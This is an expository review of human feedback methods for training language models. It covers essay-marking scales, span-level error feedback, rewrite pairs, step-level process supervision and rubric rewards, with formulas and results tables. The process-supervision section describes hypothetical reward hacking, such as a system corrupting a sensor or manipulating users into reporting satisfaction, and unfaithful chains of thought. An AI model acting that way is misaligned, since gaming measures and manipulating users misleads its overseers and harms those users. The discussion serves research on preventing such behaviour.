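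The argument for separate marks has a weak point too: it assumes that readers agree about the parts, and they may not. Haswell and Elliot describe a 1960 study by C. C. Anderson in which three markers scored 440 essays by 55 students, using a scale that Diederich had developed. Quality of thought counted for half the mark, and style and sentence structure made up the rest. Despite sharing these criteria, the markers produced discrepant marks for 78% of the students.

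In 1946, Diederich advised that two readers of the same papers should "look for the same things" and use the same scale, so that they could see where they differed and discuss it. He thought this would better protect students from one reader's quirks.

### The Diederich scale

In 1966 Diederich turned the five factors into a marking scheme for schoolteachers. The Diederich scale has eight criteria, including ideas, organisation and flavour. Mechanics became a longer list of faults that included punctuation, spelling and handwriting. The teacher gives each criterion a mark from 1 to 5, multiplies each mark by a weight and adds up the results. The scale was popular with researchers for more than two decades, but few people use it today.

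Its critics thought it impoverished the reading of student work. Haswell (2014), in *Paul B. Diederich?*, quotes the writing scholar Bob Broad's charge that the 1961 study "set out to simplify and standardize" evaluation, and admits he made similar criticisms in 1998. Haswell changed his mind after reading Diederich's unpublished papers. Diederich had wanted schools to replace bare grades with folders of evidence about each student, and around 1952 he drafted an index of 97 items for this purpose. Haswell thinks the 1966 scale was meant to give teachers a "common vocabulary" for resolving their differences, in place of the "blur" of general impressions, and not to give each paper a single score.

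Many users added the eight marks into a single score anyway. That total is still more informative than an overall impression in one respect, because its weights are written down and anyone can dispute how much spelling counts. An impression marker's weights are unstated and may change from one essay to the next.

There is also some evidence that marks for separate aspects can be more valid. *Linear Models of Writing Assessments* (1984) compared several statistical models of writing quality, using essays from a December 1979 College Board examination. The most valid models were built on separate ratings of discourse, syntax and vocabulary. The study measured validity against school English grades and students' ratings of their own writing, neither of which is a very exact measure of writing ability.

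Analytic marks still describe a whole text. In two experiments on training language models, raters marked particular stretches of it.

### Three kinds of error in a model's answers

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained one language model on marked errors and another on whole-response preferences. Both started from the same model, and the same group of raters gave both kinds of feedback.

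The task was to answer a question using a few Wikipedia passages. Many of the questions were ambiguous. Canada, for example, had two prime ministers in 1920, so a good answer to "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?" names both Robert Borden and Arthur Meighen and explains when each held office. The researchers first trained a fairly small model, T5-large, on 1,000 human-written answers. Fifteen raters, selected with a qualification test, then marked the model's answers to 2,853 further training questions and 500 development questions.

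Raters highlighted two kinds of error. The first was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, and the second was incorrect or unverifiable facts. Raters also listed any information from the passages that the answer should have included but didn't, and wrote a corrected version. They did not check the facts in irrelevant text, which helps explain why 76% of the highlighted errors were of the first kind. Three quarters of the answers were incomplete.

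Two raters marked the same 300 answers, and they rarely chose exactly the same boundaries for a span. They agreed much more often on whether a larger unit contained an error, so the researchers built their rewards on those units:

| Error | Unit | Raters agreed on |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Sub-sentence | 83% of units |
| Incorrect or unverifiable fact | Sentence | 92% |
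| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% |

A sub-sentence here is any part of a sentence between commas or semicolons. The percentages are not corrected for chance agreement. The "span-level" feedback reached the model in a coarser form than the raters gave it, because a sentence counted as false if raters highlighted a factual error in any part of it.

For the comparison model, the raters compared four answers to each question in all six possible pairs, choosing the better answer or calling a tie. They were instructed to consider every error they could find but not to mark any. Each task took about six minutes per question.

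### From marked errors to rewards

Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each kind of error. The relevance model gives each sub-sentence +1 if it predicts no error and −1 if it predicts one, and the factual model does the same for each sentence. The completeness model is still holistic. It gives the whole answer one score and is trained on pairs of answers, like an ordinary preference model.

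A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The reward for the token at position t is

r(t) = Σₖ Σⱼ [t = T(k, j)] · wₖ · Rₖ(j) − β · log(P(t) / P₀(t)).

Here k is the kind of error and j numbers the units of the answer. T(k, j) is the position of the last token in unit j. The square bracket equals 1 at that position and 0 elsewhere, so each reward arrives when its unit ends. Rₖ(j) is the reward model's score, and wₖ is the weight for that kind of error. The last term penalizes drift from the original model. P(t) is the probability the model in training assigns to the token, P₀(t) is the probability the original model assigned to it, and β sets the size of the penalty.

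The researchers illustrate the rewards with the question of whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The model's two-sentence answer begins with the false claim that water takes longer to boil there, followed by the correct explanation that water boils at a lower temperature. Neither sentence contains a comma, so each is also a single sub-sentence. The reward weights are 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness.

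At the end of the first sentence, the relevance model gives +1 and the factual model gives −1, so the reward is 0.3 − 0.5, or −0.2. At the end of the second, both give +1. If the completeness model also gives the finished answer +1, the reward there is 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.3, or 1.1. With β at 0.3, a token that the language model has become twice as likely to choose since training began also incurs a penalty of 0.3 × ln 2, or about 0.21. A preference model would give this answer only one score, after its last token, which is −0.35 in the researchers' illustration.

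The researchers then trained the model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO relies on another network, the value model, to estimate at each token how much reward is still to come. It makes tokens more likely when they lead to more reward than the value model expected and less likely when they lead to less, and it limits how much one update can change. The quantity that decides the direction is the advantage,

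A(t) = Σ (γλ)^(s − t) · [r(s) + γ·V(s + 1) − V(s)],

where the sum runs over every position s from t to the end of the answer, V is the value model's estimate, and γ and λ control how far credit spreads back to earlier tokens.

Continuing the example, suppose the value model predicts a reward of 0.8 from the first sentence and 1.1 from the second, γ is 1, and the drift penalty is zero. At the end of the first sentence, the bracket is −0.2 + 1.1 − 1.9, or −1.0. With λ at 0.95, the researchers' setting, the tokens of that sentence receive a negative advantage that shrinks by 5% with each token back from the end, so training discourages the false sentence. The second sentence, which is true, receives exactly the predicted 1.1, so its advantage is zero and training neither encourages nor discourages it.

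Now suppose the only reward is −0.35 at the end and the value model predicted 0.5 throughout. The last word of the true sentence gets an advantage of −0.85. With λ at 0.99, the setting for the preference-trained model, the end of the false sentence thirteen words earlier gets about −0.75. Training discourages both sentences, and the true one slightly more. A better value model would lower its estimate as soon as the false sentence appeared, but it would have to learn to do so from rewards for whole answers.

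### The same judgment delivered sooner

Another experiment by Wu and colleagues tested whether the timing of rewards matters on its own. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to produce less toxic text when continuing provocative prompts. Toxicity was the only kind of error, which they scored with Perspective, an existing classifier trained on millions of human ratings of online comments.

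One version of the model received a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the whole text. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the toxicity of the text before that sentence minus its toxicity afterwards. When these rewards are added up, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving the toxicity at the start minus the toxicity at the end. The total reward for a given text was therefore the same in both versions, apart from a constant, and only the timing differed.

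Rewarding each sentence worked better than giving a single reward for the whole continuation. The researchers took the toxicity score of the most toxic of four continuations for each prompt and averaged these scores over prompts. The average was 0.192 for the untrained model, 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards. Sentence rewards also kept the text more fluent and reduced toxicity in fewer training steps. No rater marked a span in this experiment, so it is evidence about training algorithms, not about what people notice. It still suggests that knowing where a fault lies is useful even when the overall judgment is the same. The continuations were at most 48 tokens long, so the advantage might be larger for long answers, where a single reward has more text to cover.

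### What the marked errors changed

For the question-answering task, the researchers used the three reward models to score each trained model's answers to 948 test questions. The first two columns give the share of units in which the reward model detected no error.

| Training | Relevance | Facts | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 written answers | 0.513 | 0.749 | −0.053 |
| The same, then preferences | 0.482 | 0.781 | 0.101 |
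| The same, then marked errors | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 |
| All 3,853 written answers | 0.508 | 0.756 | 0.044 |

These scores favour the fine-grained model, which was trained against the same three reward models. Human ratings of answers to 200 of the test questions are better evidence, and they show mostly the same result. The fine-grained model made fewer errors of relevance and fact than the preference-trained one. Compared with the starting model, the preference-trained model made fewer factual errors but produced more irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text. Raters found the fine-grained model's answer more complete in 19.5% of cases, less complete in 9.5% and equally complete in 71%.

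They were less decisive about overall quality. They preferred the fine-grained model's answer in 30.5% of cases and the preference-trained model's in 24.5%, and called the remaining 45% a tie. On 200 questions that is 61 wins against 49, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the preference-trained model was trained on this kind of judgment, so even matching it would be a good result for the fine-grained model.

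The fine-grained model also produced more factual and complete answers than the model trained on all 3,853 human-written answers. Writing an answer takes about fifteen minutes, more than twice as long as marking the errors in a response.

This may be partly because specific errors are easier for a reward model to learn. The relevance model classified 69.6% of sub-sentences correctly, and the factual model 77.8% of sentences. The completeness model picked the right answer from a pair 70.9% of the time, while the preference model did so only 57.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Wu and colleagues conclude that overall judgments of long answers are more ambiguous and subjective than judgments of one kind of fault.

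The last two figures are not quite comparable, however, because raters did not directly judge which answer in a pair was more complete. The researchers matched each rater's corrected answer to sentences in the passages, then used a formula to calculate which of the model's answers covered more of those sentences. Labels from a formula are more consistent than people's opinions, so they should be easier for a reward model to predict.

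The researchers examined twenty of the relevance model's mistakes and found that all concerned background information, which the raters had sometimes accepted and sometimes rejected. The model rarely marked a direct answer as irrelevant. Even a narrow category such as "irrelevant" left room for the differences of taste that Diederich had found among readers of essays.

### Rewards that compete

Separate rewards can conflict. During training, the factual reward rose steadily, but the relevance reward rose for about 250 steps and then fell, while the completeness reward fell at first and then rose. A model can avoid irrelevance by writing little and avoid omissions by writing a lot, so raising either the relevance or the completeness reward tends to lower the other.

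The researchers tested this by removing one reward at a time and training the model again. These results come from the development questions:

| Rewards used | Relevance | Facts | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |
| Without facts | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 94 |

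When trained without the relevance reward, the model copied long extracts from the passages. Without the factual reward, it answered directly and often wrongly. Asked how much it cost to raise the *Costa Concordia*, a cruise ship that capsized off Italy in 2012, it answered about $2 billion, which the passages gave as the total cost of the disaster, including compensation and scrapping. Without the completeness reward, its answers were concise and mostly accurate but left out useful background.

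Changing the weights had similar but milder effects. Raising the relevance weight from 0.3 to 0.4 reduced the average answer length from 99 to 75 and the share of sentences without a factual error from 0.816 to 0.760. Lowering the weight to 0.2 increased the average length to 110 and that share to 0.860. Wu and colleagues present this as an advantage, because a developer can adjust the model for users who want brief answers or thorough ones.

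The weights work like those in Diederich's scale. A rater who compares whole answers also weighs relevance against completeness, but without stating how, and another rater may weigh them differently. Separate rewards make the developer set the balance explicitly. They do not show which balance is right, and Wu and colleagues chose their weights by trying various combinations until all three rewards rose during training. The method also needs error categories, and the researchers acknowledge that defining suitable ones for each new task takes considerable work.

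### Rewriting what a reader dislikes

Marked spans can also be used without a reward model. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had a model revise the passages people disliked, then trained it to prefer the revised version to the original.

The researchers object to ordinary preferences because usually neither of two sampled responses is better in every way, so a rater has to weigh one set of faults against another. A comparison also cannot teach the model anything that neither response contains. The researchers liken standard preference training to Darwinian selection among existing traits, and their own method to Lamarck's theory, in which individuals adapt and pass on what they acquire.

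The responses came from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. Each answered a demanding question about a restaurant or business review, news article, Wikipedia page or AI research paper. In a pilot study, three people highlighted passages they liked or disliked in 100 responses and explained why in their own words. The researchers sorted the explanations into 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one, such as being too wordy or misrepresenting the source.

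Four new annotators then read responses in pairs. They highlighted what they liked and disliked, ticked the reasons that applied, and finally said which response was better. The 277 annotated responses contain 145 liked spans and 1,303 disliked spans, or nearly five dislikes per response. Annotators highlighted about 115,000 words in all, an average of roughly eighty words per span, so many spans must have covered whole paragraphs.

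The same Llama model then rewrote each response from left to right, changing one disliked span at a time and keeping the earlier changes. A response with three disliked spans produced four versions and three training pairs, each made up of one version and the next. If a rater had marked only the false sentence about boiling water, the two versions would differ mainly in that sentence, so the pair would indicate to the training algorithm where the improvement was. Software compared successive versions and discarded any sequence in which one step changed several places, and the model then tried again. The 277 responses yielded 1,303 pairs.

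The four annotators agreed moderately about which response was better, with a kappa of 0.47 on 100 items that they all judged, but their agreement on exact spans and reasons was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues reply that the annotators left faults unmarked rather than disagreed about them. Nobody had asked them to mark every fault, so an annotator who left a sentence unmarked might well have accepted another's complaint about it. On this view, the variety of marks shows the range of preferences that a model should satisfy.

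The reply is reasonable, because two editors can mark different sentences in a draft without disagreeing about either, but the study did not test it. The researchers could have shown each annotator the others' marks and asked whether they were fair. Without such a check, the 1,303 complaints the model learned from may include some that most readers would reject.

Marking added little time. Annotators took an average of 455 seconds to mark and compare a pair of responses, and 419 seconds just to compare them. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that careful reading takes most of the time in either case.

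### Results of training on rewrites

The researchers trained several versions of the model and asked four people to compare the versions' responses to 40 new prompts, which produced 263 judgments. They converted the judgments into Elo ratings, a form of the Bradley–Terry model in which a difference of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The confidence intervals are for the difference between each version and the best one.

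| Training data | Elo from human judges | 95% interval for difference from best |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1383 | −305 to −71 |
| Final rewrites, as examples to imitate | 1377 | −310 to −70 |
| Whole-response preferences | 1465 | −247 to −4 |
| Original against first edit | 1525 | −183 to +52 |
| Original against final rewrite | 1612 | −155 to +52 |
| Stepwise pairs, cut to 277 | 1620 | −120 to +105 |
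| All 1,303 stepwise pairs | 1634 | Best model |

In human judgments, the best model was rated 1634, 169 points above the model trained on ordinary preferences (1465). By the Elo formula, judges should prefer its response about 73% of the time. The interval for the difference runs from 4 to 247 points, or 51% to 81%, so the size of the gain is very uncertain. An automated judge made 2,898 comparisons on 138 prompts and found a clearer gap, rating the two models 1629 and 1376.

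The gain did not come from having more pairs. The version trained on 277 stepwise pairs, the same number the preference-trained model had, did almost as well as the one trained on all 1,303. The small steps may not matter much either, because pairing each original with its final rewrite gave a rating of 1612, a difference from 1634 that is well within chance.

The models trained on edits also had a head start because, unlike the preference-trained model, they had all first learned to imitate the final rewrites. But the second row of the table shows that this imitation alone achieved nothing. The rewrites helped only when training compared them with the versions they had improved. How much the people contributed is less clear, because the researchers did not train a model on rewrites that Llama had made without human marks.

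Such similar pairs were also difficult to train on. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains on preferences without a reward model, worked best for the ordinary preferences, but on the stepwise pairs it sometimes made the model's output collapse. Earlier research had found that when two texts are nearly identical, DPO can make both less likely, including the preferred one. CH-Wang and colleagues instead used a variant designed for contrasting versions of a text. They add that an intermediate version may not be an improvement, since a half-edited response can be inconsistent in style or purpose.

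## The case for labelling each step of reasoning

A rater who highlights errors in an answer about Canadian prime ministers can usually judge each sentence by itself. In a mathematical solution, later steps use the results of earlier ones, so one mistake can make every line after it wrong. Raters who label steps have to read them in order, and they need a rule for labelling the steps that follow a mistake. Their labels depend less on taste, because a step of arithmetic is right or wrong, while readers can reasonably disagree about what is irrelevant or too wordy.

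Supporters of step-level feedback also argue that it is safer. Outcome supervision trains a model only on judgments of its final results, which they think will teach capable models to produce results that merely look good. They propose process supervision instead, which judges every intermediate step.

### After the first mistake

Suppose that pens come in packs of three at £2 a pack, and that delivery costs £1 per order. A model works out the cost of twelve pens:

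1. Twelve pens make three packs.
2. Three packs cost £6.
3. Delivery costs £1.
4. The total is £7.

The right total is £9, because twelve pens make four packs. The only mistake is in the first step. The arithmetic in the second and fourth steps is correct but uses a wrong number, and the third step is unrelated to the mistake.

Researchers label such solutions differently. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, counted a step as correct only if everything up to that point was correct, so they would have labelled all four steps incorrect. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had raters stop at the first mistake, which would leave the last three steps unlabelled. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning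 with LLMs*, would call the first step a native error, accept the third, and call the second and fourth accumulation errors, meaning that they are valid in themselves but rest on a false premise. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about sound recordings, has an intermediate rule, under which a step that only restates an earlier error can pass, but one that uses it to reach a further conclusion fails.

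The two older rules are easier for the rater, who only has to find one place in the solution, but they lose information. Mukherjee and colleagues object that discarding everything after the first mistake hides the difference between a model that makes one mistake and a model that makes several.

### The safety argument

Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) set out the argument in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, on behalf of Ought, a research organisation. One of their examples is an AI system that advises a business. A developer could train it on outcomes, by rewarding decisions that later made money, or on process, by rewarding decisions that a human supervisor, with time and AI tools to examine them, thinks are good before the results are known.

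Stuhlmüller and Byun give two reasons to prefer process supervision. First, outcomes are often unavailable, since nobody can wait thirty years to grade a thirty-year forecast. Second, a system trained on outcomes has an incentive to game whatever measures them. If corrupting a sensor or an institution is the easiest way to a high score, they expect a sufficiently capable system to do it eventually. They call process supervision "safety by construction" because when people reward only steps that they understand and endorse, there is no final measurement to corrupt. Holden Karnofsky, another early proponent, got the idea mainly from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, according to *Thoughts on process-based supervision*.

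Uesato and colleagues describe a subtler kind of gaming. An assistant trained to maximise a user's total satisfaction might steer the user towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If the reward for each action comes only from a judgment of that action, a later change in the user's preferences cannot raise the reward for the action that caused it. The assistant might still influence the user, but training would not push it to do so.

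This works only if the training algorithm keeps the steps separate. PPO, for example, passes credit back to earlier tokens, so a model could still learn to take an early step because it makes later steps score well. Uesato and colleagues avoided this in one of their methods by treating each step as a separate episode with its own reward. *MONA* (2025) develops the same idea by replacing later rewards with an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be. A single step could still fool the overseer, but *MONA* treats this as an easier problem than a plan spread over many steps.

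The other part of the safety argument concerns right answers reached by bad reasoning. One of the models that Uesato and colleagues trained was asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It correctly calculated six masks a day, then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", multiplied by two and answered 12. A program that checks only final answers would give this full marks, though a teacher would not want to show the solution to a pupil.

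Stronger models also reach right answers through faulty reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) used 32 questions on which every right answer from a weaker model had rested on faulty reasoning. On these questions, the reasoning was faulty in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Because the researchers chose the questions to provoke this fault, the figures do not show how common it is in ordinary use. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, checked a random sample of right answers by hand and found that faulty reasoning became more common as the problems got harder.

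Process supervision faces two serious objections. The first is that it may make models worse at their tasks, in which case few developers will use it. Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that training a whole system on its results can almost always do better by any single measure, and that such systems have beaten more structured ones in computer vision and language processing. The second objection is that a model's written steps need not match the computation that produced its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that rewarding the written steps might make them a less faithful record of that computation, although it might also make the reasoning safer.

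### A tie on answers but not on reasoning

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of supervision on a task in ordinary language. They used a model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school math word problems. Final-answer error is the share of problems on which the model gives the wrong number. Reasoning error, which they call trace error, is the share of solutions with the right answer in which human raters found at least one wrong step. They measured these separately because a developer can easily filter out wrong answers, but bad reasoning behind a right answer goes unnoticed.

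The most outcome-based method started with a model that had seen only five worked examples. The model generated 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers trained it on those with the right final answer, then repeated the process. The most process-based method trained the model to imitate solutions written by people.

To choose a final solution from 96 attempts, the researchers either took a majority vote on the answer or used a reward model. They trained one reward model to predict, after each step, whether the solution would end in the right answer. They trained the other on labels from raters, who compared each solution with a reference solution and marked the first major mistake, meaning a false statement or a step that the model would have to undo to succeed. Only 21 of 91 candidates passed the raters' qualification test, and they produced 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

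| Trained on | Solution chosen by | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Step reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The first two methods nearly tied on final answers but differed greatly on reasoning. Outcome supervision also required much less labelling, since it needed only a number for each problem. A developer who cared only about the answer would have had little reason to collect more labels.

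But neither of those two methods used step labels. The large difference in reasoning error came from imitating human solutions. The last two rows isolate the effect of the step labels, which reduced error by only 0.7 points on final answers and 0.9 on reasoning. When the researchers then trained the imitating model with each reward model, the outcome version had slightly lower error on both final answers (12.7% against 12.9%) and reasoning (3.4% against 3.8%).

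The outcome reward model did so well because it had learned to judge steps. Its predictions agreed with the raters' step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained to predict only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that such a model finds it easier to recognise a correct step than to work out the answer. When they used this reward model to train the model that had seen only five worked examples, its reasoning error fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warn that the effect may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer. In other tasks, bad behaviour can improve the measured result, as when an assistant manipulates a user into reporting satisfaction.

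The reasoning figures are also less exact than they look, because each is an average of two raters' judgments. The step reward model's figure is 3.5%, but both raters found a mistake in only 0.5% of solutions, and at least one found a mistake in 6.5%. The differences among the best models are much smaller than the gap between those two percentages.

Raters looking for the first mistake in the training solutions agreed 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.915. They agreed 87% of the time on whether a solution with a right answer was sound throughout, but kappa was only 0.34. The researchers attribute the lower kappa to mistakes being subtler when the answer is right. But much of the drop comes from higher chance agreement, which, calculated from the reported figures, was about 6% for the first task and 80% for the second, where most solutions were sound. Even so, a kappa of 0.34 is a problem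 for the safety argument, because step labels are supposed to help most when bad reasoning leads to a right answer.

### Eight hundred thousand labels

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI tried process supervision on a much larger scale. They used GPT-4 and MATH, a harder set of problems from school mathematics competitions. Raters labelled each step positive, negative or neutral. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, nearly fifty times as many solutions as Uesato and colleagues had.

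The neutral label was for doubtful cases, but the paper defines it in two ways. In the main text, a neutral step is ambiguous, for instance because it is subtly misleading, or valid but a poor idea. In the raters' instructions, it is a correct and reasonable step that brings the solution no closer. "Let us restate the problem" would be neutral under the second definition but probably not the first. The researchers could postpone deciding how to treat neutral steps, and they eventually counted them as correct.

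The researchers showed raters convincing wrong answers, meaning solutions that the current reward model scored highly but that ended in the wrong number. They chose these over a random selection because marking an obvious blunder teaches the reward model little, whereas in each convincing wrong answer the model had missed at least one mistake. They retrained the reward model several times during the project and used each new version to choose the next solutions.

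Ending the labels at the first mistake saved time and made the comparison with outcome supervision fairer. Both kinds of feedback show whether a solution contains a mistake, so the step labels add only the location of the first one. Labelling later steps would have increased the advantage of process supervision. Lightman and colleagues think the location is valuable mainly on hard problems, where most attempts contain an error and marking a whole solution wrong therefore adds little information.

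### From step scores to a solution score

A process-supervised reward model gives each step a probability of being correct. To choose between whole solutions, a developer has to turn these into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

The result is the probability that every step is correct. The steps need not be independent, as long as each p is the probability that a step is correct given that all the earlier ones are. Stopping the labelling at the first mistake helps meet this condition, because nearly all the labelled steps then follow correct ones.

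If a solution's four steps score 0.99, 0.98, 0.60 and 0.95, their product is 0.55, mostly because of the doubtful third step. If a solution has twenty steps that each score 0.97, the product is 0.54, so the reward model ranks it slightly lower even though none of its steps is doubtful.

That ranking is right if each of the twenty steps has a 3% chance of being wrong, since the solution would then contain a mistake 46% of the time. But a reward model may give 0.97 to steps that are plainly correct, because its scores never quite reach 1. Length alone then lowers the total score, and the same reasoning set out in ten steps at 0.97 each would score 0.74 instead of 0.54.

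Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring rule is slightly biased against longer solutions. They also tried using the lowest step score, which would rate the twenty-step solution at 0.97 and the other at 0.60. This removes the penalty for repeated small doubts but treats a solution with one doubtful step the same as one with five. In their tests, the two rules performed almost equally well.

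Multiplying the step scores is wrong for some other reward models. Uesato and colleagues trained theirs to predict whether all the steps so far were correct, so its last score already covers the whole solution. For the four-step example, it would ideally give 0.99, 0.97, 0.58 and 0.55. Multiplying these would give 0.31, which is too low because it counts the same doubts repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score alone worked better than the product for reward models trained on automatic labels. Many developers make such labels by having a model complete the solution several times from each step and counting how often it reaches the right answer, so a score learned from them predicts the final result.

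### The result and the stand-in for raters

The main test used 500 MATH problems. GPT-4 generated 1,860 solutions to each, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest.

| Method of choosing | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Process-supervised reward model | 78.2% |
| Outcome-supervised reward model | 72.4% |
| Majority vote | 69.6% |

The process-supervised model's lead grew as it had more solutions to choose from. A larger pool contains more convincing wrong answers, so a reward model that often mistakes them for correct ones gains less from it. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, which GPT-4 could not have seen in training, the process-supervised model chose a correct solution for 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-supervised model and 61.3% for majority voting.

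The models in these comparisons differed in more than the kind of label. The outcome-supervised model learned from 100 randomly chosen solutions per problem, a set more than ten times the size of PRM800K. PRM800K was unsuitable for training this model because the researchers had filled that dataset with wrong answers. Some of the outcome-supervised model's labels were also misleading, because final-answer checking approved solutions that reached the right answer through bad reasoning.

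Repeating the study with human raters would have cost too much, so the researchers used their large process-supervised reward model to label solutions instead. They generated between 1 and 200 solutions per problem with a much smaller model, then trained three series of small reward models on the same solutions. The first series learned from the large model's labels for each step up to the first mistake, the second only from its label of the whole solution as correct or incorrect, and the third from whether the final answer was right.

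The small models trained on step labels did best at every dataset size. Those trained on the large model's overall verdicts came second, and those trained on final-answer checks came last. This separates two benefits that the main test had mixed together. Overall verdicts beat final-answer checks because a judge who reads the reasoning can reject a right answer reached by luck. Step labels beat overall verdicts because step labels also mark where the mistake is. Only this second benefit is unique to step labels, since a person who read a solution carefully and gave a single verdict would provide the first.

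The researchers used the same setup to test how they chose which solutions to label. They estimated that labelling mostly convincing wrong answers was about 2.6 times as efficient as labelling answers picked at random. They also tried repeatedly retraining the model that selected the solutions, as they had when collecting the human labels, but this was unstable and brought no improvement.

The best-controlled evidence for step labels contains no new human judgments, because a large model supplied the labels. That model had learned from people, but it applied one standard throughout, whereas human raters get tired and disagree. Its labels may also have been easier for another language model to learn. Either difference could exaggerate the advantage a developer would get from paying raters to label steps.

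Lightman and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Uesato and colleagues to the amount of data. In the small-scale experiment, a little process supervision did about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, roughly the comparison Uesato and colleagues had made. Process supervision did better when both had plenty of data. The explanation is plausible, but the two studies also used different models and problems of very different difficulty.

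Safety measures often make a model less capable, a loss known as an alignment tax. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) says that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, at least in mathematics. It also says that the method trains a model to produce reasoning "endorsed by humans", but the study did not test this. The researchers trained reward models to choose among solutions and deliberately did not use reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions. Training a model to score well with the step reward model might improve its reasoning, or it might teach the model to write steps that the reward model wrongly accepts.

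It is also unclear whether the method would work as well outside mathematics. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) call it an open question whether models that learn from step labels in mathematics can find errors in fields such as medicine and law, where arguments are harder to divide into steps.

Lightman and colleagues also graded the chosen solutions only by their final answers, so they never measured reasoning error, which had shown the larger difference in the earlier study. Zhang and colleagues later found that reward models can rank differently when tested on finding mistakes than when tested on choosing right answers. They trained the same kind of reward model on PRM800K and on two larger sets of automatic labels, one from a language model that judged each step and the other from completed solutions. The model trained on human labels was the best at finding the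 first mistake, scoring 56.5 out of 100 against 46.5 and 40.1 for the other two. But when choosing among eight solutions, it picked a right answer 64.9% of the time, behind the others at 65.3% and 65.9%, and a majority vote did better than all three at 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues partly attribute this to the low scores that a good judge of reasoning gives to right answers with flawed steps, which lower its result on a test that counts only right answers.

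## The case for having people write criteria and models apply them

The best-controlled evidence for step labels came from a model that stood in for human raters. Supporters of a third position also want a model to do the rating, but with criteria written by experts. The experts write a rubric listing what a good response must do, and a language model, called the judge, checks each response against it. Expert time is expensive, but a single rubric can be used for every response a model gives to the same question during training, which is far more than people could read.

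Developers use rubrics mainly where no program can check the answer. HealthBench, an OpenAI test, pairs 5,000 medical conversations with about 48,000 criteria that clinicians wrote. Rubrics are also useful in mathematics, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), because they can penalise faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer.

### From a checklist to a reward

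Suppose a parent writes that their baby has a fever, and a doctor lists three criteria for the reply:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Says that a baby under three months with a fever needs urgent medical care | 1.0 |
| Describes other warning signs, such as trouble breathing | 0.7 |
| Reminds the parent to offer fluids | 0.3 |

The weights are those that Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave to essential, important and optional criteria. The judge reads a reply and answers yes or no to each criterion. The reward is

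R = Σⱼ wⱼ·cⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ,

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the judge says the reply meets it and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable between questions with long and short rubrics.

Reply A gives only the urgent advice and earns 1.0 / 2.0, or 0.5. Reply B describes the warning signs and mentions fluids but leaves out the urgent advice, and also earns 0.5. Reply C does all three and earns 1.

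Most of the studies below then train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several replies to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides the result by the spread of the group's rewards. The average here is 0.67, so training makes C more likely and discourages A and B equally.

The criteria are analytic, but the reward is again one number for the whole response. The judge's verdicts show that B lacks the urgent advice, but the training algorithm receives only the 0.5 and applies the result to every token of the reply. A developer can therefore use a rubric to see what is wrong with a response, but the rubric doesn't solve the credit assignment problem, which Wu and colleagues had reduced by attaching rewards to marked sentences.

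### What the criteria add

Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested it on 1,000 others. In all the versions below, the judge gave each response a single mark out of ten, but the guidance given to the judge differed.

| Judge's guidance | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
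| Rubric a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

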